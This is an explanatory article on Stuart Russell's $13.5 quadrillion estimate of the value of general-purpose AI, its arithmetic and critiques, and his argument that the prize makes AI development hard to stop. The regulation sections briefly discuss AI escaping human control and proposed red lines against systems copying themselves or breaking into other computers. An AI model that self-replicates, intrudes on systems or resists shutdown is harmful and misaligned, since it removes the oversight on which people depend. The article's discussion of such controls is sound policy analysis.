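# Stuart Russell's $13.5 quadrillion estimate of the value of general-purpose AI, and the argument that AI development cannot be stopped

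## How Russell calculated $13.5 quadrillion

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that AI able to do whatever humans can do would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion ($13,500 trillion) if it gave everyone on Earth a respectable living standard. The world economy produced about $76 trillion of goods and services in the year from which Russell took his data. He has since repeated the estimate in lectures, in testimony to the US Senate and on a podcast, usually while explaining why he expects investment in such AI to keep growing.

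Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. More than 1,500 universities use it, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge. His book *Human Compatible* is mainly about how to control AI. Russell argues that AI researchers have built machines to pursue fixed objectives, but people cannot write down what they want completely and correctly, so a capable enough machine will pursue the wrong objective very effectively. He proposes machines that start uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behavior. The $13.5 quadrillion estimate comes from a short passage on what people would gain if AI succeeded.

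### The terms

Russell uses "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an article for the journal *Daedalus*, he defined it as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any setting where humans, or collections of humans, perform well. Including collections matters because organizations produce more of an economy's output than people working alone. Russell suggests that AI could match a group of any size by running one copy of the software for each member and linking the copies with the same flows of information and control that link the members. He also includes physical work, saying in The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast interview, that AGI systems should be able to operate robots. His estimate depends on physical work because food, housing and transport make up much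 of a living standard.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Russell's $13.5 quadrillion is a single sum, the value today of extra GDP every year, forever. Economists call this the net present value. They calculate it by marking down later income, because a dollar in hand can earn interest in the meantime. The yearly rate they use is called the discount rate. At 5 percent, $105 due in one year is worth $100 today, and $105 due in twenty years is worth about $40.

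A fixed yearly income that never ends is a perpetuity. Its present value is finite, since the distant payments shrink towards nothing. With C for the yearly income and r for the discount rate:

C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + C/(1 + r)³ + … = C/r

At 5 percent, a perpetuity is worth twenty times its yearly payment. For example, a $2,000 deposit at 5 percent interest pays $100 a year forever without shrinking, so a reliable promise of $100 a year forever is worth $2,000.

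### From a living standard to a sum of money

Russell starts from the goal of sustainably raising everyone on Earth to a standard of living that people in a developed country would consider quite respectable. He takes "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In a note to *Human Compatible*, he equates that percentile with $100,000 a year, using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2016. World GDP per head that year was $10,133, according to the United Nations figures he cites.

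| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World population | $76 trillion ÷ $10,133 | about 7.5 billion |
| World GDP at the target | 7.5 billion × $100,000 | $750 trillion a year |
| Extra GDP | $750 trillion − $76 trillion | $674 trillion a year |
| Net present value | $674 trillion ÷ 0.05 | $13,480 trillion |

Russell gives the two GDP totals, the difference between them and the final sum, which he rounds to $13,500 trillion. He leaves the number of people implicit in his data.

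Russell does not specify whether the $100,000 is the income of a person or a household, but the multiplication works only if it goes to every person, including children. A family of four would then account for $400,000 of output a year, so the target is more generous than it first looks. He also compares a survey figure for income with GDP per head, although some of GDP never reaches anyone as income, such as the part that replaces worn-out machinery.

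None of these four steps depends on what AI can do. The factor of ten comes from the living standard Russell chose. If he had picked $50,000 a head, the same arithmetic would have given about $6 quadrillion. The $13.5 quadrillion is best read as the value of reaching that standard. AI would be worth that much if it raised the world to that standard and the world economy would otherwise have stayed at $76 trillion.

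### A slower arrival

Dividing by 0.05 assumes the whole $674 trillion a year is available from the start. Russell relaxes this assumption in note 56 to the chapter, where he writes that if "the GDP growth phases in over ten years or twenty years", the value falls to $9,400 trillion or $6,800 trillion. He repeated these values in *Daedalus* as $9.4 quadrillion and $6.8 quadrillion, but wrote there of the technology phasing in, which could mean that output climbs during those years or that it stays flat until they end. In note 56, the GDP growth itself phases in, so output climbs throughout the period.

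He gives no formula in either place. Steady percentage growth fits both of his values, however. To get from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, world GDP would have to grow by about 26 percent a year for ten years, or 12 percent a year for twenty. If one then multiplies income by 0.95 for each year of delay, the totals come to $9,380 trillion and $6,815 trillion. Other paths miss:

| How the extra GDP builds up | Ten years ($ quadrillion) | Twenty years ($ quadrillion) |
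|---|---|---|
| Russell's values | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Steady percentage growth, multiplying by 0.95 a year | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Steady percentage growth, dividing by 1.05 a year | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Straight line | 10.4 to 10.9 | 8.4 to 8.8 |
| Nothing until the end, then everything | 8.3 | 5.1 |

The multiplier of 0.95 may also explain why Russell calls his 5 percent a "discount factor", where an economist would write "discount rate". In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, a discount factor is a number just below one by which the program multiplies each later reward. The difference doesn't change the $13.5 quadrillion estimate, because an income that starts immediately and is discounted by a factor of 0.95 a year is also worth twenty times its yearly amount.

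Steady percentage growth yields less than straight-line growth because most of the rise comes late. Halfway through a ten-year phase-in, world GDP would be only about $239 trillion, compared with $413 trillion under straight-line growth. Spreading the gain over twenty years removes half of the original $13.5 quadrillion, even though the economy ends up just as large.

In the same note, Russell cites a far larger estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who popularized the idea that intelligent machines could set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines. Good valued human-level AI at one "megaKeynes" or more, meaning at least a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes. A 1963 estimate had put Keynes's contributions at £100 billion, so a megaKeynes is about $2.2 million trillion in 2016 dollars, or some 160 times Russell's figure. Good based his valuation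 mainly on the chance that AI would ensure the survival of the human race, though he later wondered whether the value should have been negative.

### Where the extra output would come from

Russell concedes in *Human Compatible* that these are "all made-up numbers" unless one has some idea of how AI could raise living standards. He starts by observing that the average person cannot consume more than the average person produces. Output per person therefore has to rise tenfold, which means each hour of human work must produce far more than it does now.

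His main example is a taxi company. If ten people can manage one thousand driverless taxis, each of them supplies a hundred times as much transport as a driver with one car. But driverless taxis alone would save only the drivers' wages, and a fare also has to cover the price of the car, which includes the cost of steel and ore. Russell therefore extends the example to car factories and mines, and points out that some iron-ore operations in northern Australia are already almost completely automated.

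Engineers had to develop the self-driving car and the self-operating mine separately, each at great expense. With general-purpose AI, they wouldn't have to, because one kind of system could learn every job. Russell calls the result "everything as a service", by analogy with travel. In the McKinsey interview *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, he said a journey to Australia two hundred years ago would have taken five or ten years, probably cost billions in modern terms, needed hundreds or thousands of people to fit out and man the ships, and carried about an 80 percent chance of death. Now he taps his phone and is there the next day. His slides for a 2020 lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, list the cost as $1 billion in 1800 and $1,000 in 2020. He then proposed the same reduction for everything else, from running a conference to building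 hospitals and training surgeons. In the book, he writes that, "politics and economics aside", everyone could have an organization of software agents and robots on call.

The travel story shows what such a service would be like for the customer, but it is less helpful for explaining where the gain would come from. Flights to Australia became cheap because engineers invented aircraft, whereas Russell's tenfold rise assumes no further inventions as important as that. It relies on AI systems to "employ what we already have more effectively and at greater scale". On this view, the technology for a good house or a good school already exists, but most of the world lacks enough skilled labor, at a low enough price, to provide them.

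He compares this with the last tenfold rise in world GDP per head, which took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and required railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a tenfold rise is possible, but weaker evidence that it could happen quickly. Tenfold growth over 190 years averages about 1.2 percent a year, and the two phase-in scenarios require roughly ten and twenty times that rate.

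### Russell's caveats

Russell offers the figure "in very crude terms" as a rough guide to the value of human-level AI, and only if such AI brings everyone the living standard he describes. A few pages later in *Human Compatible*, he discusses things that AI cannot make more of. Land and raw materials are finite, so population cannot grow without limit and not everyone can have a mansion in a private park. Status is also finite, because only 1 percent of people can be in the top 1 percent on any measure. If happiness depends on being in that group, the other 99 percent will be unhappy however well they live.

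The point about status affects the estimate more directly than Russell suggests. Part of the benefit of an income at the 88th percentile in the United States is being able to outbid most other people for things like a house near a good school or a view of the sea. Raising everyone to the same income would not give everyone that advantage.

In *Daedalus*, Russell added political obstacles. Corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology and its benefits, and economic incentives may in some circumstances slow its spread. He also expected land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. All of this would reduce what people gain, but he did not adjust the $13.5 quadrillion for any of it.

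Other omissions lower the estimate. Russell leaves out better health, individual tutoring for every child and faster science, all of which he expects from general-purpose AI. GDP also misses much of the value of free goods and services, such as search engines. Russell cites a survey in which the median American adult wanted at least $17,500 to give up search engines for a year.

### The figure since 2019

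A later account of Russell's estimate gave a larger figure. His 2020 slides still had "$13.5Q", beside a tenfold increase in world GDP. In late 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series by a prominent thinker. The first, *The Biggest Event in Human History* (2021), was broadcast on December 1. An accompanying BBC article, *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, put his estimate at 14 quadrillion dollars. It described a GDP of around ten times the current level as "equivalent to" that sum, which conflates a yearly flow with a present value. By Russell's reckoning, ten times current GDP was about $750 trillion a year, while the quadrillions are the present value of the extra GDP from all future years combined.

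A few months later the *Daedalus* article again gave $13.5 quadrillion, so the 14 was probably just a rounder number for a general audience. (The unrounded $13,480 trillion is closer to 13 quadrillion, and becomes 14 only if it is first rounded to 13.5.) Russell gave the value as "about 14 quadrillion dollars" in his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He still based it on a tenfold rise in GDP, and gave no reason for using 14 instead of 13.5.

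By December 2025 Russell was using a figure of $15 quadrillion. On The Diary Of A CEO he described it as the value "which I've estimated", and the host, Steven Bartlett, later spoke of AI companies winning "the $15 quadrillion prize". Russell did not explain the increase in the interview. He may have rounded again or used newer population and GDP figures. Only the book and the *Daedalus* article give the GDP totals and discount rate needed to redo the calculation, and both lead to $13.5 quadrillion.

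## Russell's argument that the prize makes AI development hard to stop

Russell uses his estimate in chapter 5 of *Human Compatible*, where he considers whether people should stop building general-purpose AI. He begins with what he calls the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only because humans let them. Humans could end up in the same position if they build machines much more intelligent than themselves. Russell grants that if nothing else mattered, the only plausible response for now would be to try to ban human-level, general-purpose AI. He then argues that nobody should expect such a ban.

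### The case against a ban

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. General-purpose AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars.
2. A prize of that size gives companies and governments enormous momentum, which will overwhelm objections based on a vague unease about smarter machines.
3. A ban would have to forbid ideas. Researchers make progress mainly by solving mathematical problems on whiteboards around the world, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid.
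4. Even if lawmakers did know, they could not expect to enforce the ban.
5. A ban on general-purpose research alone would leave a gap, because work on narrow tools for game playing, medical diagnosis or travel planning often produces general techniques.
6. AI researchers, and the governments and corporations that control laws and budgets, are therefore very unlikely to end progress in AI.
7. If ending progress is the only way to solve the gorilla problem, nobody will solve it.

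The prize would give people a reason to evade or repeal a ban, and they could get away with evading it because the research can be done at a whiteboard. If a ban were easy to enforce, governments might keep it in place despite the money. Russell also objects to a ban on principle ("How dare anyone tell me what I can and cannot think about?"), but that objection has no bearing on whether a ban would work.

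Because a ban can't be achieved, Russell writes, the only approach likely to work is to understand why better AI might be a bad thing. His answer is that giving machines fixed objectives is dangerous. He calls this the King Midas problem, for the king who was granted the golden touch he had asked for and then starved. He proposes machines that are unsure what people want and so would have reason to defer to them. Solving the Midas problem would therefore solve the gorilla problem too, and researchers could go on pursuing the prize.

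But the money that makes AI development hard to stop also makes it hard to redirect toward a safer design that takes longer to build. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, Russell discussed large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He saw no obvious way to fix their core problems except to abandon them, in their present form, as a route to general-purpose AI. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon because billions of dollars a month were going into them. He added in a footnote that his own alternative was far too undeveloped for regulators to require.

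### The magnet

Russell's wording of the argument grew stronger between 2019 and 2023. He gave the last two versions to the Senate on the same day, one in writing and one aloud, according to the hearing transcript, the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

| Date and source | On momentum | On investment in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, *Human Compatible* | An end to progress is "very unlikely" | Tens of billions of dollars a year, "minuscule" beside the prize |
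| 2022, Russell in *Daedalus* | Momentum "appears unstoppable" and will increase as the goal nears | The prize towers over current spending |
| July 2023, Russell's written testimony | A "gigantic magnet" whose force grows as people get closer | "A rounding error"; eight organizations had raised $20 billion in three months |
| July 2023, U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary | A "huge magnet in the future pulling us forward" | Roughly $10 billion a month for AGI startups |

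Discounting is one reason the pull would grow as general-purpose AI gets closer. The $13.5 quadrillion is the value of the extra income if all of it started now. At a 5 percent discount rate, the same income is worth $5.1 quadrillion today if it starts in twenty years, $8.3 quadrillion if it starts in ten, and $10.6 quadrillion if it starts in five. The value rises by 5 percent with each year that the start gets closer.

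That increase is slow, but the present value can rise or fall much faster when people change their minds about the date. Russell quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who had thought that AGI was at least 30 to 50 years away and now put it at 5 to 20. Moving the date from 40 years away to 12 raises the present value from $1.9 quadrillion to $7.5 quadrillion. A year earlier, Russell had endorsed a 1977 guess by another pioneer, John McCarthy, that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". If AGI were 500 years away, the prize would be worth about $340,000 today.

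All these values also assume that success is certain. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of success would value the prize at only a tenth as much. Technical progress therefore increases the incentive to invest by shortening the wait and improving the odds, while a run of disappointing results would reduce it.

Russell compares one year's investment with the value of all future gains, which exaggerates the gap. At $10 billion a month, AGI startups were receiving about one part in 117,000 of $14 quadrillion each year. Compared with a single year of the extra GDP, $674 trillion, the share is about one part in 5,600. That is still tiny, so his point holds, although no investor could expect to receive all of that GDP.

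### A precedent from biology

In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses the claim that nobody can control research, and he is less sure there that restraint must fail. He gives the example of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, which began to worry biologists in the early 1970s. Two meetings at Asilomar in California, in 1973 and 1975, led to a moratorium and then to safety guidelines matched to the risk of each experiment. Scientists judged some experiments, such as those with toxin genes, too hazardous to allow.

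The US National Institutes of Health, which funds nearly all basic medical research in the country, built the recommendations into its guidelines. Since 2000 those guidelines have ruled out funding for heritable changes to the human genome, and more than fifty countries have banned such changes by law. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genomes of three embryos and that babies had been born from at least two of them, which caused an international outcry. By the time Russell finished the book, He Jiankui appeared to be under house arrest and a panel of leading scientists had called for a formal moratorium.

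Russell calls the lesson of heritable gene editing for AI "mixed". People held back from research with huge potential, and the research had not moved underground or to countries without rules, as feared. But heritable gene editing is easy to identify, requires specialized equipment and human subjects, and belongs to a branch of medicine that regulators already watched closely. None of this was true of general-purpose AI, and nobody had yet devised a plausible regulation to curtail AI research.

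Russell doesn't estimate the monetary value of heritable gene editing, so the case cannot show that people would hold back from a technology worth quadrillions of dollars. It does suggest that the difficulty of writing a rule matters at least as much as the size of the prize.

### Rules for products and chips

In July 2023 Russell told the Senate that some commentators considered AI impossible to regulate, and that he "strongly" disagreed. His written testimony gave nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as counterexamples. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches are subject to far more regulations than AI systems. In each case the provider has to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He proposed that governments license AI providers, register hardware, software and possibly large training runs,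 and require a way of shutting systems down.

Russell still accepted the whiteboard argument. He told the senators that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify their precursors. He also thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. But he now proposed enforcing the rules through chips, which can be physically inspected, unlike equations. Only a few producers can make the most advanced chips, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. Regulators might therefore require computers to refuse any program that lacks a proof of safety. An early version could check only that an authorized producer had signed the program cryptographically. Russell acknowledged that the switch would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

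In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023, Russell (2023) reduced his advice to the principle that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. Since "safe" was too vague to enforce, he proposed starting with red lines against obviously unacceptable behavior. These would prohibit systems from copying themselves, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. Providers would have to shut down any system that crossed a line and withdraw it from the market, including every copy of an open-source system.

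He cited the agreements on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, as precedents for international rules. He reasoned that agreement should be possible, "problems notwithstanding", because every state wants AI to remain under human control. A CFC is a specific chemical, and a reactor is a large plant that inspectors can visit. In 2019 he had found these features missing from AI. The agreements are therefore better precedents for controlling chips than for controlling research.

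### The calls he signed

Russell has signed one call for a pause and one for a prohibition. The first, an open letter in 2023, asked for a six-month pause on more advanced AI. On Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast, he complained that people had misread it as a ban on AI research. He wanted companies to stop developing and releasing more powerful models long enough for regulation to catch up. He added that companies should not build AGI until they know how to keep control of it, and compared going ahead without that knowledge to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions.

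He also signed the May 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not include a call for a pause. At the Senate hearing in July, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the state of AI to the Gold Rush.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, released its Statement on Superintelligence, which Russell signed. The statement called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, which should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it, according to the text in Asia Times. Russell described it more mildly, as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according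 to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In January 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the signatories had not meant to demand a ban. He said AGI should wait until its makers know how to make it safe in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

His explanation is milder than the word "prohibition" suggests, but the condition he stresses is hard to meet. In the same interview, he said that "safe" is easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to, but very hard for a technology with countless uses. He again proposed red lines, this time including a rule that AI must never advise terrorists on biological weapons.

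Russell also argued that many of the promised benefits do not require AGI, citing the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. Delaying AGI would therefore sacrifice fewer of those benefits. This argument is in some tension with his *Daedalus* article, in which he expected far greater benefits from general-purpose AI than from any collection of narrow systems.

### The race and the bubble

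In 2025 and 2026 Russell increasingly described the people running AI companies as trapped. He said one chief executive feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In a 2025 press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he said that if the heads of these companies try to slow down or leave the race, "they'll just get replaced". In February 2026 he told an Indian audience that nearly all the leading chief executives admit there is an enormous risk to humanity and say in private, "I wish I could stop". Only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said so publicly, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

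Most of this is Russell's account of private conversations, and blaming the race also gives executives an excuse for staying in it. If his account is right, though, the prize keeps companies from stopping voluntarily. A company that stops gives up its chance of the prize without preventing anyone else from winning it, so its investors have reason to replace its chief executive.

Russell proposes government action as the remedy. In an interview carried by Japan Today, he said he was at the Indian summit because it helps if each government understands the issue. International Business Times' *AI Companies Are Warning About Frontier Development* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he was still urging people to take the executives' warnings seriously.

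Russell was much less confident that the investment would last. He told Handelsblatt that AGI would need new ideas, which he declined to describe. His gut feeling was that there was a 25 percent chance the breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble burst. He put the chance of a burst at 75 percent, because revenue from existing capabilities could not justify such huge investments. He thought the breakthroughs would in some ways be worse than a burst, because companies would then have AGI and no way to control it.

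AI investment could be a bubble even if AGI would eventually be worth $14 quadrillion. Spending can be tiny compared with that value and still be far more than investors can recover in time. But a burst bubble would slow development without any ban, so anyone who expects one can hardly regard the momentum as unstoppable in every sense.

### Whether the positions fit together

People often support measures they expect to fail, so Russell's signature on a call for a prohibition does not show that he expects governments to agree to one. He also did not argue that the prize makes every kind of control unworkable. On one reading of his views, the prize is too large for voluntary restraint or outright bans on research to work, but safety rules enforced by governments still could.

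Russell draws much of this distinction himself. In *Human Compatible* he compares warnings about AI to warnings about containment failures at nuclear plants, which are not attempts to ban nuclear physics. He made the same distinction when defending the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. He has also changed his mind about what regulators can do. In 2019 he knew of no plausible form that a regulation to curtail AI research could take, but in 2023 he suggested that governments register large training runs and control what chips will run.

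Russell says less about why a prize large enough to defeat a ban would not also defeat a safety rule. He came closest to explaining this at the Senate hearing, where he said that no government agency could match the money going into AI, so the task was to direct that money toward safety. If regulators recalled a system until its maker could show that it would never repeat a violation, the maker might go out of business. That risk would give companies a strong incentive to understand their own systems or redesign them.

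One reason for the distinction is that a company under a permanent ban can reach the prize only by evading the law or getting it repealed, while a company under a safety rule can also reach it by making its system safe.

Nobody can yet prove a general-purpose system safe. Until someone can, a strict version of Russell's rule would amount to a ban on release, and companies would have as much to gain from weakening it as from weakening any other ban. Russell described this kind of pressure on the World Economic Forum podcast, where he said that technology companies had spent decades telling governments that regulation kills innovation, until governments became afraid to pass laws. The red lines are easier to defend because they forbid conduct that few companies would openly claim a right to, but Russell concedes that a system could comply with all of them and still be dangerous.

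## Is the estimate the right size?

No economist appears to have published a critique that names Russell's $13.5 quadrillion. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the figure without disputing it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), to support the claim that AGI could raise living standards. Standard economics still offers several ways to test it. Unless attributed to someone else, the calculations below are new and start from Russell's inputs.

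### Changing the inputs

Changing one of Russell's assumptions at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption | Value today ($ quadrillion) |
|---|---|
| Russell's inputs, with a discount rate of 5 percent | 13.5 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | 22.5 |
| Discount rate of 7 percent | 9.6 |
| Discount rate of 10 percent | 6.7 |
| The economy grows 3 percent a year with or without AI, after the initial jump | 33.7 |
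| The AI economy stays at $750 trillion while the baseline grows 3 percent a year | 11.7 |
| World GDP starts at $115 trillion, after adjusting for local prices | 12.7 |

No single discount rate is correct. An investor in a risky venture might demand 10 percent, while a government thinking about future generations might use 3 percent. AI could also raise the rate, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. A boom that multiplied incomes by ten within twenty years would probably push interest rates well above 5 percent, which favors the lower totals.

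Growth matters even more. Russell keeps the gap between the two economies at $674 trillion forever. If both grow by 3 percent a year, the gap does too, and its present value is C/(r − g), where g is the growth rate. That is $674 trillion divided by 0.02, or $33.7 quadrillion. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. Growth of 4 percent would give $67.4 quadrillion, and growth of 5 percent would give no finite value.

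If only the baseline grows, it reaches $750 trillion after about 76 years, and the gain from AI then ends. The total is still $11.7 quadrillion, because at a 5 percent discount rate the income from year 77 onwards made up only about 2 percent of Russell's original sum.

Russell's figure of $76 trillion for world GDP appears to use market exchange rates. These understate living standards in poor countries, where a haircut or a rented room costs much less than in the United States. Adjusting for local prices raises world GDP for 2016 by about half, to roughly $115 trillion. It would then have to multiply by six and a half, instead of ten, to reach $750 trillion. The $13.5 quadrillion estimate would barely change, because $750 trillion is so much larger than either starting point.

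### Costs and bottlenecks

Russell counts the extra output but not the cost of the robots, power stations and factories that would produce it. Data centers alone are expensive. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and that the American buildout will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the American railroad or electrification booms took.

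It is also less than a thousandth of $13.5 quadrillion, but data centers are only part of the cost. Rich economies have very roughly three dollars' worth of buildings and equipment for every dollar of yearly output. At that ratio, the extra $674 trillion a year would need about $2,000 trillion of new capital. Replacing 5 percent of that capital each year would cost another $100 trillion a year. Subtracting both costs leaves about $9.4 quadrillion.

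The best reply is that AI would make the machines cheaper too, since robots could build robots. But today's factories would still have to build the first robots, and $2,000 trillion is about 27 years of world output at the 2016 level. People could build up that much capital only gradually, using output that AI had already added. The missing costs therefore cast more doubt on the assumption that the gain is immediate than on its eventual size.

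Russell accepts that land is one of the limits. If a fifth of the target living standard consisted of things AI cannot make more of, such as well-located land, the estimate would fall from $13.5 quadrillion to about $10.8 quadrillion.

Work can be a bottleneck too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A company that designs phones brilliantly still has to manufacture and sell them. In his model with Chris Tonetti, an infinite supply of one input raises GDP only by that input's share of GDP. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent.

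Software is only one kind of work, though. Russell's AI could by definition do every kind, so human labor would no longer limit production. Other limits would remain, such as energy, materials and the time experiments take. Russell points out in *Human Compatible* that a machine testing a cancer drug on an animal must either wait several weeks or run a simulation, which needs biological knowledge nobody has yet. Jones thinks growth could eventually explode as machines take over the weak links one by one, but that this would happen slowly. His example is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years to develop since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

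### What GDP misses

GDP counts output at its price, so it measures abundance badly when prices collapse. If robots made meals a hundred times cheaper and people ate the same food as before, spending on meals would fall by 99 percent. Similarly, Jones notes that he carries 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as in the early 1970s, yet computing still earns only a few percent of the economy's income.

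Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but entirely new products are hard to compare with old ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that AI can bring large benefits "with a weak or delayed GDP signal" when quality improves rapidly or outputs are free.

Russell can answer this objection because he starts from a living standard, not a GDP forecast. His $750 trillion is best understood as the cost of that standard at 2016 prices. People could reach that standard even if GDP, measured at the new low prices, stayed far below $750 trillion. On that reading, though, the $13.5 quadrillion can't be used to estimate how much money anyone would collect.

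The estimate may also be too low, because Russell assumes no major inventions and no improvement in health. Inventions could be worth as much as everything he counts. If the economy grows 2 percent a year with or without AI, general-purpose AI is worth $22.5 quadrillion. If inventions raise growth in the AI economy to 3 percent, it is worth $35 quadrillion.

Longer lives would add a smaller but still large amount. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000. If everyone on Earth reached an American living standard and then lived one year longer, the extra year would be worth about $1.9 quadrillion in total at that rate. If the extra year came forty years from now, it would be worth about $270 trillion today.

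### Growth estimates and results so far

Economists who study advanced AI usually estimate how fast the economy would grow, whereas Russell chooses its eventual size. Tobias Sytsma (2025) of the research organization RAND simulated two futures up to 2045 in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers completely, and people can copy it as needed. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and its GDP in 2045 was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

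That is a big effect, but much smaller than Russell's. If world GDP grew by 3.8 percent a year from $76 trillion, it would take about 61 years to reach $750 trillion. Measured against a flat baseline, general-purpose AI would then be worth about $2.6 quadrillion. This lowers the total far more than any discount rate in the table above.

The results vary widely around that average, however. In simulations where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, Sytsma found growth advantages of 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Those simulations are closest to the AI Russell has in mind, and they come near the growth his ten-year phase-in needs. Sytsma also assumes that the safety problem has been solved and that the transition has no major costs, so his results are better read as an upper bound than as a forecast.

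Measured gains are tiny compared with Russell's estimate. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Adding the stock market boom raised the effect to about 0.6 percent. Both figures reflect spending on AI and exclude what AI produces. Furman thinks productivity is starting to rise, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation.

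Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI had so far had small effects on productivity and that most firms were using it lightly or not at all.

This suggests that better AI need not raise output quickly, but it doesn't refute Russell, who was valuing a technology that could do everything people do. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, writes that the abilities of AI agents have grown exponentially while the wider economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged". *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) attributes part of this gap to coordination, because agents must work well together, as well as being good at individual tasks, before they can transform organizations. Russell's definition of general-purpose AI already includes matching groups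 of people, so if the paper is right, much of the value he estimated depends on an ability that most benchmarks do not yet measure.

### The cost of delay

Taken at face value, Russell's estimate implies that if the extra income starts a year later, its present value falls by about $640 trillion, more than eight times what the world produced in 2016. Even with a twenty-year phase-in, a year's delay would cost about $320 trillion.

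But the estimate assumes that the AI is safe and that everyone shares the gains. If a disaster might instead permanently wipe out all of the estimated value, delay could be worthwhile. A year's delay reduces that value by about 5 percent, so in purely financial terms it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points.

The size of the yearly gain doesn't affect this comparison, because doubling it would double both the cost of waiting and the cost of losing everything. A larger gain is therefore not in itself a reason to hurry. The discount rate and growth do matter. If the economy grows 3 percent a year with or without AI, a year's delay still costs about $640 trillion, but the potential loss rises to $33.7 quadrillion, so reducing the risk of that loss by 2 percentage points is enough to justify the delay.

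A five-point reduction is still a demanding test. If the risk is only 2 percent, no amount of safety work can reduce it by five points, and nobody knows how much safety work could reduce the risk in a year.

Sytsma estimates a much lower cost of restraint. He calculates that giving up fully autonomous AI until 2045 would make sense if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. Russell's total is about 177 times annual world GDP. Much of the difference is because Russell counts gains forever, assumes an immediate tenfold rise in GDP, and compares the result with a world that has no advanced AI.

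In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) argues that Americans should get more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the money invested so far amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. That is a good answer to people who worry about wasting the investment, but not to someone who believes Russell's figure, for whom the main cost of delay is the future income that people would miss.

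### Growth against the risk of extinction

Adding up dollars leaves out the value of the lives a disaster would end. It also treats an extra dollar as worth the same to rich and poor people. Jones addresses both problems in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but that each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He then works out how long people should keep using it.

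His $250,000 for a year of life is about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk is as bad as the growth is good, and they should stop.

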